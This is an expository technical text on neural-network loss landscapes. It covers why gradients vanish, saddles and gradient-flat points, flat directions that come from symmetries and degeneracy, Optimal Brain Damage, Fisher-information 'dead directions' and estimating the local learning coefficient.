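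Later work on splitting weights into components has moved away from gradient scores. Goodfire has extended the approach to a full language model, building on methods that use ablation instead. The objector wanted roughly this change, but the original method also had other problems, including results that depended heavily on its settings.

On balance, the objection is right about particular places, above all queries and keys, but there is little support for the broad claim that gradients miss whatever a network has learned best. Saturation does not by itself show that something has been learned, since noise can silence a unit and large random weights can saturate one before training begins. A direct test would measure one component's gradient and the effect of patching it at checkpoints throughout a training run. If learning causes the saturation, the patching effect should grow and stay large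 while the gradient first rises and then falls. This test would also help assess a similar suggestion by Sundararajan and colleagues about image classifiers.

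## When the loss gradient is zero: minimum, saddle or stalled training

Gradient descent updates the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to them, so it stops when that gradient is zero. The network may still have more to learn. The weights may be at a minimum or a saddle point, or the gradient may have become tiny while the loss could still fall a long way.

### Zero on average and zero on every example

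For cross-entropy, the negative log-probability loss introduced earlier, the gradient for each logit is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) derives this for a set of n examples, where each difference is also divided by n.

Suppose ten training examples have the same input, but seven are labeled A and three are labeled B. The best possible prediction gives A a probability of 0.7. The gradient at A's logit, which is the predicted probability minus the target, is then −0.3 on each of the seven examples and +0.7 on each of the three. These add up to zero, and the loss is at a true minimum.

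Now suppose that every example has the label A and that the logit gap in favour of A equals a single weight w. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ) and its gradient is −1/(1 + eʷ), which is −0.000045 at w = 10 and −0.000000002 at w = 20. The loss keeps falling as w grows, so it has no minimum, but training slows down. With a step size of 1, moving w from 10 to 11 takes about 38,000 steps.

Real classifiers behave similarly. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) reports that in several networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the size of the weights kept growing roughly logarithmically after the loss was close to zero. It also notes that squared error, unlike cross-entropy, can reach zero.

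Computing the gradient separately for each example distinguishes the two cases. At the minimum with mixed labels, the individual gradients are large and cancel. When the network has fit the examples confidently, the individual gradients are all tiny, and limited precision can round them to exactly zero, which is the softmax collapse described earlier.

A zero gradient may also be specific to the loss. *Which Negatives Matter?* (2026) trained a model to match images with detailed captions, using a standard loss that rewards scoring true pairs above mismatched ones. The median gradient over the sampled batches was exactly zero in five of ten passes through the data. With a modified loss, about half the batches had gradients below 0.001, but the rest had gradients around 100, even in the last pass. By then the learning rate had fallen to 2 × 10⁻⁸, so even these large gradients hardly moved the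 weights.

The size of a gradient doesn't show on its own whether training has finished, because the change in a weight also depends on the learning rate. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) studies why gradients are so small when language models train on batches of text, and derives an upper bound on their size that shrinks with batch size under certain assumptions. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) needed large learning rates to make up for these small gradients. With rates of 100 to 300, and a limit on some irregularly large gradients, it came much closer to Adam, the usual optimiser, which adjusts the step for each weight.

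### Whether large networks reach a stationary point

The loss gradient may never get close to zero, even in a successful run. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) measured its size over the full training set instead of a batch. With good optimisers, it fell on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT. For GPT-2 it hardly fell, and on ImageNet it rose, although the loss was still improving in both cases.

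*Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) reports that the gradient norm rose near the end of training in a 120-million-parameter language model and in an ImageNet classifier. A correction to the optimiser removed most of the rise in the language model. In the classifier, it removed the final jump, but the norm still increased slowly over the whole run.

The weights may also keep moving after the loss has levelled off. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, found that they still made large movements through flat regions. Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, start from evidence that weights trained with SGD often oscillate indefinitely, and analyse what such networks learn without assuming that the weights settle.

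*Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) proves that weight decay can rule out a stationary point altogether. Suppose that multiplying a group of weights ζ by any positive number leaves the network's output unchanged, which is common when a normalisation step follows them. The data loss then has zero slope along ζ. Weight decay adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖ζ‖², with λ > 0, whose slope along ζ is λ‖ζ‖. The total gradient therefore can't be zero unless all the weights in ζ are zero.

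Whether gradient descent settles at a minimum also depends on the step size. Along a direction with curvature λ, gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from a minimum by 1 − ηλ at each step. If λ is above 2/η, this factor is below −1 and the weights jump back and forth across the minimum, landing further from it each time. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that the largest curvature typically hovers just above 2/η. The loss goes up and down over short periods but falls over longer ones.

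Most of these models are small by current standards, so they provide limited evidence about the largest ones. They do show that the loss gradient can still be sizeable at the end of training without anything being wrong, and that the loss curve can be flat even when the gradient isn't zero.

### What the Hessian distinguishes

When the gradient seems to be zero, the Hessian of the loss gives the curvature in every direction. Its eigenvalues distinguish a minimum from a saddle, as long as none is zero. The table gives a two-weight example of each case at x = y = 0.

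| Kind of point | Example | Gradient | Curvatures | Where the loss falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | x² + y² | 0 | 2 and 2 | nowhere nearby |
| Saddle | x² − y² | 0 | 2 and −2 | along y, both ways |
| Minimum with a flat direction | x² + y⁴ | 0 | 2 and 0 | nowhere nearby |
| Saddle with a flat direction | x² + y³ | 0 | 2 and 0 | towards negative y |
| Gradient-flat point | x² + y | 1 along y | 2 and 0 | towards negative y |

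At a gradient-flat point, the gradient is nonzero, but the Hessian multiplied by the gradient is zero. A small step along the gradient therefore leaves the gradient almost unchanged.

A saddle can look like a minimum for a long time. With a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of −1, the distance from the saddle grows by 1% per step. Starting a millionth of a unit away, the weights need about 1,400 steps to move one unit, and the loss curve is flat for most of that time. A quick test is to move the weights slightly along the direction of most negative curvature and resume training.

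Saddles often arise because two weights multiply each other. If a network's output is uv and the target is 1, the loss is ½(1 − uv)². At u = v = 0, changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0, so both gradients are zero. The point is a saddle because the Hessian's eigenvalues there are +1 and −1, and raising both weights together lowers the loss.

Wu, Şimşek and Ged (2025), in *Loss Landscape of Shallow ReLU-like Neural Networks*, identify the hidden units that prevent a stationary point from being a local minimum in networks with one hidden layer. In a network with a single output, an "escape neuron" is a hidden unit whose output weight is zero, but whose input weights could change direction so that the loss has a nonzero slope with respect to that output weight. A stationary point of such a network is a local minimum if and only if it has no escape neurons.

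One definition of a stationary point also covers the corners that ReLUs create, where the gradient doesn't exist. It requires that the loss not slope downwards in any direction from the point, so the bottom of |x| counts but the top of −|x| doesn't. Networks that start with very small weights often pass near a series of saddles during training. Their loss plateaus near each saddle and drops steeply in between.

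A plateau can correspond to a sensible but incomplete solution. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) studies text in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. It shows that the gradient is close to zero when a simplified transformer predicts from fewer tokens than that. One term in the bound on the gradient depends on how accurately the shorter rule can be estimated from the context, and the other vanishes as attention becomes sharper.

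### Searches that stopped at the wrong points

Researchers studying minima and saddles need methods that converge to both, because ordinary gradient descent almost never ends at a saddle. Frye, Simon and colleagues (2020) found in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* that such methods often stop where the gradient is not zero.

One way to find critical points is to minimise half the squared length of the gradient, ½‖g‖², which is zero at every critical point. By the chain rule, the gradient of this quantity is Hg, where H is the Hessian of the loss, so the search stops when Hg is zero, even if g is not. Newton's method has the same weakness. It solves for a step p that makes the predicted gradient g + Hp zero. If Hg is zero, no step can change the component of the predicted gradient along g, and the best choice is p = 0.

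Frye and colleagues illustrate this with

f(x, y) = ¼x⁴ − 3x² + 9x + 0.9y⁴ + 5y² + 40

The only critical point is at x = −3, y = 0. Along x, the slope is x³ − 6x + 9 and the curvature is 3x² − 6. At x = √2 the curvature is zero, but the slope is 3.34, a local minimum. Many searches settle there, with a squared gradient of about 11. If the squared gradient started thousands of times larger, 11 looks like zero on an ordinary plot.

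They then ran a Newton method 100 times on a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input (4 × 4 images of digits). Only 14% of the runs reached a squared gradient below 10⁻¹⁰, their threshold for a likely critical point. Another 28% ended in gradient-flat regions, and the rest ended in neither. In one gradient-flat run the squared gradient was 2 × 10⁻⁵, which was smaller than any value they saw during normal training but still 200,000 times the threshold.

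These results cast doubt on an influential explanation of why neural networks are easy to train. Dauphin and colleagues in 2014, and Pennington and Bahri in 2017, reported that critical points with a high loss had many directions of negative curvature and those with a low loss had few, which suggested that bad local minima were rare. Frye and colleagues found a similar pattern at points that mostly weren't critical. Pennington and Bahri accepted points with squared gradients of up to 10⁻⁶, a range in which most of Frye and colleagues' runs failed to find critical points. Dauphin and colleagues gave no threshold.

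The thesis *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions* (Frye, 2020) describes how the project began as a failed attempt to reproduce the two studies. The team first suspected its own code and found mistakes, which it corrected using a linear autoencoder, whose critical points are known exactly. The searches still failed on non-linear networks. Frye concludes that the earlier results "need an asterisk".

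Frye and colleagues inferred from the published thresholds that earlier searches for critical points may have stopped in gradient-flat regions, where the gradient g isn't zero but its product with the Hessian, Hg, is close to zero. They didn't test the original points, and bad minima could still be rare in practice. The problem affects these searches more than training, because ordinary gradient descent follows the nonzero gradient through such a region. To check a supposed critical point, one can compute Hg with one extra backward pass and compare its length with that of g. If Hg is much smaller than the typical curvature times g, the search may have stopped in a gradient-flat region rather than near a critical point.

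### Losses that keep falling as the weights grow

Training can stall in a different kind of flat region. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen et al., 2025) reports channels along which the loss falls extremely slowly while some of the weights grow without limit.

In a typical channel, the input weights of two units become almost equal, while their output weights grow with opposite signs. Their outputs nearly cancel, and what remains is a useful difference:

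(a/2ε)[σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)] → a(Δ·x)σ′(w·x)

Here σ is the activation function, x is the input, w is the average of the two sets of input weights, Δ is the direction between them and ε is half the distance between them. As ε shrinks, the pair approaches a gated unit, which multiplies a weighted sum by the slope of σ. An ordinary pair of units can only approximate this function.

Near the end of the channel, the loss is about L₀ + kε², where L₀ is its limit and k is a positive constant. The difference D between the output weights is a/ε, so the loss is about L₀ + ka²/D² and its slope along D is about −2ka²/D³. When D grows from 10 to 100, the slope becomes about 1,000 times smaller.

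Meanwhile the curvature in other directions grows in proportion to 1/ε². With a fixed step size η, the curvature eventually reaches the limit 2/η and the optimiser gets stuck. The weights then stay finite and the loss hardly changes, so the point looks like a flat local minimum. Quartering the step size only halves the ε at which this happens.

Training from random starting weights had a substantial probability of ending in a channel on every dataset that Martinelli and colleagues tested, and a higher probability when the target function was rough. The final losses were similar to those at ordinary minima, so ending in a channel isn't necessarily bad. Signs of a channel are pairs of units with nearly identical input weights and large, opposite output weights. Reducing ε by hand and then continuing to train shows whether the loss can still fall. The experiments used small networks, mainly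 on regression tasks, and the frequency of channels in large models is still unknown.

For some tasks, the loss approaches its best possible value only as the network's parameters grow without bound. Kranz, Gallon and colleagues (2025), in *SAD Neural Networks*, prove this for polynomial targets of degree two or more, given enough data, a large enough network and a smooth activation function, such as GELU, that grows no faster than linearly. The growth limit means the network's output can't grow as fast as the polynomial, so the two can't be identical. The smoothness makes the mismatch detectable on a finite dataset.

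The network can still get arbitrarily close. For the target x² and the activation softplus, σ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), it can use

(4/ε²)[σ(εx) + σ(−εx) − 2σ(0)]

The error is about ε²x⁴/24, which approaches zero as ε shrinks but never reaches it. Meanwhile, the output weights grow as 4/ε², so they are 400 when ε = 0.1.

Kranz and colleagues prove more generally that when many smooth networks are trained with infinitely small steps, the weights either converge to a critical point or grow without limit while the loss approaches a fixed value. If a run on a polynomial target gets close enough to zero loss, the weights must grow without limit. In experiments with ordinary optimisers, the weights also grew as the loss fell, on polynomials and on handwritten digits.

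However, ReLU networks do have a minimum on these targets, so the result doesn't hold for them. Weight decay also prevents the divergence. A tiny gradient is therefore most suspicious when the weights are still growing and training uses no weight decay.

### Policies and attention heads that stop learning

Reinforcement learning can stall because a model has become nearly certain of a poor choice. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a model a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an intermediate amount c for a safe fallback, such as saying that it doesn't know. The expected reward is J = p_S + c·p_F, where p_S and p_F are the probabilities of success and fallback.

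If a softmax over three logits sets these probabilities, the slope of J with respect to the success logit is p_S(1 − J). Suppose c is 0.4 and the model falls back 99.8% of the time, succeeds 0.1% of the time and fails 0.1% of the time. J is then about 0.4 and the slope is only 0.0006, even though consistent success would raise J to 1.

They tested this in a maze where reaching the goal was hard and reaching a safe square was easy. With c = 0.4, two standard algorithms soon produced a policy that always went to the safe square. The same happened at every tested value of c of 0.3 or higher, but at 0.1 this fallback almost disappeared. This fits the incentives, since the safe square is the better choice while the success rate is below c.

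Their remedy is to maximise

(1 − c) ln p_S + c ln(1 − p_E)

where p_E is the probability of an error. The logarithms act as barriers, because the first falls without limit as p_S approaches 0 and the second does so as p_E approaches 1. In the example above, the slope for the success logit rises from 0.0006 to 0.6. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting had an error rate of 8.9%, compared with 79.1% for training that rewarded only success. The success rate was 3.1 percentage points lower.

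The guarantee applies to the exact gradient, but training estimates the gradient from a limited number of attempts. If every attempt at a problem ends in fallback, the estimate is zero with either objective. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 1.6%. The log barrier is therefore probably better at preventing collapse than at reversing it.

An attention head can get stuck in a similar way. If the wrong token has nearly all the attention, the softmax is saturated, so training is slow to raise the right token's score or lower the wrong one's. Zhao and Du (2026) argue in *Syntax vs. Semantics* that this delays learning when a head first attends to common surface patterns and later needs to attend to meaning.

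They trained a small transformer on artificial code, where early attention went mostly to symbols such as "=" and ";". Accuracy rose sharply when attention moved to the variables. The timing fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the small gradient caused the delay. Early in training, the gradients for variable tokens were also about as large as those for the symbols, although under the theory they should have been smaller. Changing only the initial attention scores would be a more direct test.

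### Optimal Brain Damage

Even at a true minimum, every weight has a zero gradient, including those the network can't do without, so a zero gradient doesn't mean that a weight is unimportant. LeCun, Denker and Solla's 1990 method for removing weights, Optimal Brain Damage, therefore uses curvature to rank them.

The second-order expansion that served to correct attribution patching also applies to the loss. For a change δ in the weights, it is

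ΔL ≈ Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where g is the gradient and the h's are entries of the Hessian. At a minimum, the first sum is zero. Removing a single weight w means changing it by −w and leaving the others alone, so the last sum is zero too. If h is the curvature for that weight, what remains is ½hw².

Take two weights at a minimum, w₁ = 0.1 with a curvature of 100 and w₂ = 1 with a curvature of 0.1. Both have a gradient of zero. Removing w₁ raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5, while removing w₂ raises it by ½ × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05. The smaller weight is ten times as important, so removing the smallest weights first would be a mistake.

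If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the estimate must include the first-order term, which makes it −gw + ½hw². With a gradient of 0.2, removing w₂ would lower the loss by 0.15.

A more serious error occurs when a model fits its data with high confidence. In the one-weight classifier with w = 10, the curvature is p(1 − p), or 0.000045, where p is the probability of the right class. The formula ½hw² gives an importance of 0.002. But setting w to 0 gives each class a probability of 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.69, about 300 times as much. The curvature vanishes along with the gradient, as in a saturated unit, so measuring the weight's importance requires removing it.

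Adding up the scores of several weights can also mislead, because it ignores the last sum in the expansion. If the loss is ½(w₁ − w₂)² and both weights are 1, removing either one raises the loss by 0.5, but removing both leaves it at zero. The loss has a curvature of 1 along each weight, yet it stays the same when both weights change by the same amount.

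## Where flat directions in weight space come from

The loss (u + v)², with two weights u and v, is zero wherever u = −v. From any of these points, changing either weight alone raises the loss, as with ½(w₁ − w₂)² above, but increasing one weight and decreasing the other by the same amount, however large, leaves it unchanged. The curvature is 4 along the direction (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), so the minimum has a flat direction even though the loss depends on both weights.

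A trained network usually has many flat directions. Some come from the architecture and exist regardless of what the network has learned. Others depend on how the network processes its training data, and only these are evidence about what it learned. Both kinds give the Hessian a zero eigenvalue.

### Rescaling a ReLU unit

Multiplying a ReLU's summed input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α. So if you multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by α and divide its outgoing weights by α, the network computes the same function. This gives every ReLU unit a symmetry direction, a flat direction that exists because different weights give the same function.

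A single unit with an input of 1, an incoming weight a > 0 and an outgoing weight b has output ab. If the target is 1, the loss ½(1 − ab)² is at its minimum wherever ab = 1. At each of these points, one of the two curvatures is 0 and the other is a² + b².

| a | b | Output | Larger curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 10,000 |

All three rows describe the same function, but by this measure the last minimum is 5,000 times sharper than the first. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this to argue against a popular explanation, that networks do well on new data because training finds flat minima and these generalise. They proved that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, for any minimum with a non-zero Hessian and any number you choose, there is an equivalent minimum whose largest curvature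 exceeds that number. Networks at the two minima give the same outputs on every input, so they generalise equally well.

Two other measures of flatness have similar problems. One is the volume of the connected region around the minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. For these networks that volume is infinite at every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so it can't rank those minima. The other is the highest loss within a small distance ε of the minimum. Shrinking the first layer's weights to length ε and enlarging the second layer's to match moves the minimum to within ε of a point where the first layer's weights are all zero. The network's output is constant at that point, so the loss there is usually high. Dinh and colleagues couldn't construct a similar counterexample for a version of this measure that searches only a random subset of directions.

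Rescaling also changes the size of a nonzero gradient, while an exact zero stays zero. If the output in the example is 1% too high, the gradient for b is about 0.01 when a = 1 and about 1 when a = 100.

Despite this objection, flatness and generalisation may still be related in practice. Ordinary training may never reach such lopsided weights, and Dinh and colleagues acknowledge that, among the minima it does find, those that generalise well tend to be flatter. But later work suggests that the relationship is unlikely to follow a simple rule. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) identifies three situations in two-layer ReLU networks. In the first, flatness provably implies generalisation. In the second, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly, and so do algorithms that seek flatness. In the third,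 some of the flattest solutions also generalise badly, but the algorithms still generalise well.

Language models have further symmetries. In an attention head, the weight matrix that produces the values and the one that writes the result back affect the output only through their product. In GPT-2 small, each value vector has 64 numbers, so each head has 64² = 4,096 flat directions from this symmetry. Adding the same constant to every output logit is another symmetry. An untrained network has all of these flat directions too, so they shouldn't count as evidence of what a network has learned.

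### Information the network throws away

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* (Hebbar, 2022) proposes a source of flatness that does depend on the data. Suppose a network has N weights, outputs one number per input and fits k training examples exactly. Each example puts one condition on the weights. The solutions form a surface with N − k dimensions if these conditions are independent, but the surface can have more dimensions if some conditions are redundant.

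To find the repeats, Hebbar uses behavioural gradients. The behavioural gradient of example i is gᵢ, the gradient of the network's output on that example with respect to the weights. A small step perpendicular to every gᵢ changes no output to first order. Let G be the matrix with the gᵢ as columns. Its rank is the number of behavioural gradients that aren't combinations of the others. Then

dimension of the solution surface ≤ N − rank(G)

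For squared error at zero loss, the Hessian is 2GGᵀ, so the number of non-zero curvatures equals the rank of G.

For example, the loss is (u + v)² when the output is ux₁ + vx₂ and the only training example is x = (1, 1) with a target of 0. The behavioural gradient is (1, 1). Adding the example (2, 2), also with a target of 0, gives the parallel gradient (2, 2), so the rank stays at 1 and the loss is still zero along the line u = −v, although N − k is now 0. Adding (1, 0) instead, with the same target, would raise the rank to 2 and leave a single solution, u = v = 0.

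Hebbar argues that dependent gradients usually arise because the network discards information that distinguishes its inputs. If m inputs produce identical activations at some layer, everything after that layer is the same for all of them, so their behavioural gradients can differ only in the entries for earlier weights. With P earlier weights, the m gradients span at most P + 1 dimensions, so they must be dependent if m > P + 1. Hebbar gives the condition as m > P, which is slightly too weak. ReLUs strengthen the effect because a unit that is off for all m inputs passes no gradient back to its incoming weights, which removes some of the remaining differences.

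A commenter objected that the central result is a standard theorem about smooth functions and uses no facts about neural networks, so it would be surprising if it led to a significant conclusion about them. The commenter also warned that "information loss" might just be another name for low rank. Hebbar answered that the mathematics was groundwork. He later added that the substantive claim was the one about ReLU networks, but that he no longer believed its exact form applied to practical networks. A version with nearly dependent gradients might still hold, but he doubted its value.

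The criticism seems fair, and the inequality is also weaker than it may look. Suppose a network has one weight w, outputs w² and has a target of 0. At w = 0 the behavioural gradient is 2w = 0, so the rank is 0 and the bound allows a one-dimensional set of solutions, but the only solution is w = 0. A low rank guarantees flatness to second order, but not that the weights can change without changing the loss.

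Hebbar's experiments gave the idea little support either. In networks with about 20 weights and four training examples, the dimension of the solution surface didn't predict very well which solution training would reach. With more weights, training became less likely to find solutions with unusually low rank.

Saturation can also lower the rank, even without redundancy. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* points out that a saturated softmax in an attention layer blocks the gradient, so the weights that determine where the head attends have entries close to zero in every behavioural gradient.

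### Three structures that free the weights

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, look for the causes of flat directions in the network's layers. They first replace the training loss with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the outputs of the changed network and the original on the training data. The training loss can stay the same when one example gets better and another gets worse, but the behavioural loss is zero only if every output on the training data is unchanged.

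The first cause is linear dependence between the activations in a layer. If two units always have the same activation h, a unit in the next layer with weights u and v on them receives uh + vh = (u + v)h, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing. Each such dependence adds one flat direction for every unit in the next layer, or 100 directions if that layer has 100 units. A unit that never fires is a special case, since its outgoing weights always multiply zero.

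These directions are flat only on the training data. On a new input, the two activations might differ, and the output would then depend on the individual values of u and v, not just their sum. Weight decay reduces this risk because it favours the smallest weights that fit the training data. If u + v has to be 1, it favours u = v = ½. The output then depends only on the average of the two activations, and not on the difference between them, which was always zero in training.

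The second cause is linear dependence between the gradients passed back to a layer. Suppose two units with a smooth activation function σ have the same summed input p, and the next layer adds their outputs. Raising one sum by δ and lowering the other by δ changes the total by

σ(p + δ) + σ(p − δ) − 2σ(p) ≈ σ″(p)δ²

The first-order change is zero, so the Hessian of the behavioural loss is zero in this direction. But the loss still rises in proportion to δ⁴ unless σ″(p) is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues also distinguish zero curvature from constant loss. Each dependence among the gradients gives one direction of zero curvature for every unit in the preceding layer, but higher-order terms may still change the loss along those directions.

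The third cause is ReLUs that switch on for exactly the same training inputs. When they are on, they pass their summed inputs through unchanged, so only the product of the weights before and after them matters. The units' incoming weights can therefore be mixed, and the mixing undone in the outgoing weights, as long as this doesn't change which training inputs switch the units on. A block of s such units has up to s² flat directions, of which s are the ordinary rescalings. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have a similar freedom.

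Adding up these counts would overestimate the total, because the same direction can have more than one cause. Bushnaq and colleagues don't claim that their list is complete, and they derive most of their results only for fully connected networks. Exact dependence is rare in real networks, but near-dependence has a similar effect. If a combination of activations has a typical size of 0.01, changing its weight by 1 changes the next layer's summed input by only about 0.01.

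### Fisher information and the order of a flat direction

To see whether a flat direction is free or only flat to second order, one has to move along it. A useful quantity to measure on the way is the Fisher information,

F = E[∇ln p(y|x) ∇ln p(y|x)ᵀ]

where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to output y on input x, the gradient is with respect to the weights, and the average runs over inputs and over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. Along a direction u of length 1, uᵀFu is the average squared rate at which the log-probability changes.

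Squaring prevents the cancellation that can make a loss gradient zero. In the earlier example with seven labels A and three labels B, the gradients at A's logit average zero, but their squares average 0.21. So if uᵀFu is zero, no prediction changes to first order along u.

Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, calls a direction dead if the Fisher information along it falls to zero as the weights approach a solution that fits the data exactly. Many directions in ordinary models don't count, because their Fisher information is tiny but never reaches zero. The order k of a direction describes how flat it is. The KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's grows as t²ᵏ with distance t from the solution along that direction. The Fisher information behaves like the second derivative of this divergence, so it grows as t^(2(k−1)).

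| Order k | KL divergence | Fisher information | Fisher information when t doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t² | constant | unchanged |
| 2 | t⁴ | t² | 4 times as large |
| 3 | t⁶ | t⁴ | 16 times as large |

The curvature at t = 0 is zero for both k = 2 and k = 3, so we can't tell them apart from the Hessian. A comment on *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* describes this as the basic flaw in judging flatness by second derivatives. The order also determines how much the direction contributes to the local learning coefficient, a measure of how tightly the data constrain the weights.

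### Reading the order from a trained network

Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, turns this rule into a test that needs only the finished network:

1. **Find a candidate.** For each layer, compute how its inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. A combination that hardly varies in either table is a candidate, much like the first two causes in Bushnaq and colleagues' list. Combine the candidates from the different layers into one direction u.
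2. **Move along it.** Shift the weights from their trained values θ₀ to θ₀ + tu for a range of distances t, without any further training, and compute uᵀFu at each one.
3. **Measure the slope.** Plot the logarithm of uᵀFu against the logarithm of t. If the slope of the line is s, the order is k = 1 + s/2.

The third step needs a suitable range of t. If u is slightly off, it includes a small component along a direction the network uses, which adds a small constant to the Fisher information. With a true value of t² and a constant of 0.0001, the curve is nearly flat below t = 0.01. Shirodkar therefore chooses the range in which a straight line fits best, without using the expected order.

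We can predict the order k in advance for a collapsed unit, whose incoming and outgoing weights have both shrunk to zero. If both weights grow to t, a ReLU unit's contribution to the output grows as t × t = t², so k = 2 and the Fisher information grows as t². GELU also has k = 2 because it is nearly linear around zero. With a squared ReLU, the contribution grows as t × t² = t³, so k = 3. Along an exact symmetry, the predictions never change, so the Fisher information should stay at zero apart from rounding.

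However, many symmetries follow curved paths, while the scan follows a straight line. In the single-unit example, the solutions lie on the curve ab = 1. If the scan starts at a = b = 1 and raises a by t while lowering b by t, the output is (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t². A collapsed unit whose weights both rise from 0 to t has an output of t². If the model predicts the target with noise of variance 1, the Fisher information is the squared slope of the output, which is 4t² in both cases (before scaling the directions to length 1). A slope of 2 on the plot could therefore come from either a symmetry or a collapsed unit.

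Shirodkar separates symmetry directions from directions the network uses by the size of their Fisher information. Rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves their dot products unchanged. In a fine-tuned vision transformer, a straight-line scan of this symmetry also had a slope of 2, but its Fisher information was about a million times smaller than along a direction the network uses. For the corresponding rotation of the values, it was about 10,000 times smaller.

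Size might not always be enough, since the two values in the single-unit example are equal at every t. Shirodkar also uses a safer check for a ReLU unit, which is to change only its incoming weights. This changes the network's output if the unit is working, but not if it has collapsed, because a collapsed unit's outgoing weights are zero. For a known symmetry, one can also follow the curve and confirm that the outputs stay the same.

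Choosing the right direction to scan matters just as much. In a transformer block with GELU units, the collapsed structure didn't line up with any single coordinate. Scanning along the combined direction gave an order of 1.95, close to the expected 2, while scanning along a coordinate axis gave 1.26, which could be mistaken for the order of a direction that the network still uses.

The other results mostly match the predictions. A vision transformer trained from scratch on 100 classes of ImageNet gave an order of 3.00 with squared ReLUs and about 2.02 with GELUs. For networks with no activation function, theory predicts an order equal to the number of layers, and networks with three, four and five layers gave 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07. The five-layer result is especially useful because the usual activation functions wouldn't produce an order of 5.

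The method often has no dead direction to measure. In a deep transformer trained with the Muon optimiser, no clean dead direction formed, and the scans gave unsettled values of about 1.1 and 1.5. In a small network trained with AdamW, adding noise to the targets prevented the spare units from collapsing. According to Shirodkar, networks in standard language-model pretraining are still adding structure, which happens before such directions form. The scan also tests only the candidates that the first step supplies, so it can miss dead directions.

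This is a single-author preprint, and many of its tests use small networks or structures built for the purpose. Related work such as *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) belongs to the same research programme and relies on the same theory. No one seems to have replicated the results independently yet. A useful replication would train ordinary networks with several optimisers, record the predicted order of each candidate before scanning it, and report how many candidates gave no clear result.

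## Measuring flatness and comparing it with known mechanisms

The order of a dead direction describes how flat the loss is along one line through the trained weights. The local learning coefficient combines all the directions into one number. Take every setting of the weights near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the trained network's loss, and let V(ε) be the volume that these settings fill. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, give the rule for how this volume shrinks with ε as

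V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln(1/ε))^(m−1)

where λ is the local learning coefficient, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that equals 1 in simple cases. If λ is low, the volume shrinks slowly, so the data leave the weights a lot of freedom. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, also read λ as an amount of information: specifying weights with half as much excess loss takes about λ more bits.

For a single weight w between −1 and 1 with loss w², the loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. The width of this range is 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent of ε is 1/2.

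| Loss along w | Width at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Width at ε = 10⁻⁸ | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 0.2 | 0.02 | 1/4 |
| constant (unused weight) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the widths multiply, so the contributions to λ add. A network with d weights that all have ordinary curvature therefore has λ = d/2. With the loss (u + v)², the two weights together have λ = 1/2 rather than 1, because the loss depends only on their sum.

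Rescaling a ReLU unit can make the strip of good weights much narrower, but only by a constant factor. The width still shrinks as ε^(1/2), so the coefficient λ stays the same. It therefore avoids the objection that Dinh and colleagues raised against measures of sharpness.

The learning coefficient λ can also detect some redundancy that the Hessian misses. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives the example of an output a + b − ab, with both weights at 1. Setting either weight to 0 leaves the output at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. For a target output of 1, the squared error is (1 − a)²(1 − b)². Every entry of the Hessian is zero when both weights are 1, and λ is 0 if only one weight varies. When both vary, λ = 1/2, with multiplicity m = 2.

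### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

A network with millions of weights has too many dimensions for anyone to measure the volume directly. The standard estimator, from Lau and colleagues, draws random weights near the trained weights w* and measures how much the loss L rises on average:

λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) − L(w*))

The probability of drawing w is proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²), where n is the number of training examples. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the draws favour a low loss, and the localisation strength γ sets how strongly they favour points near w*.

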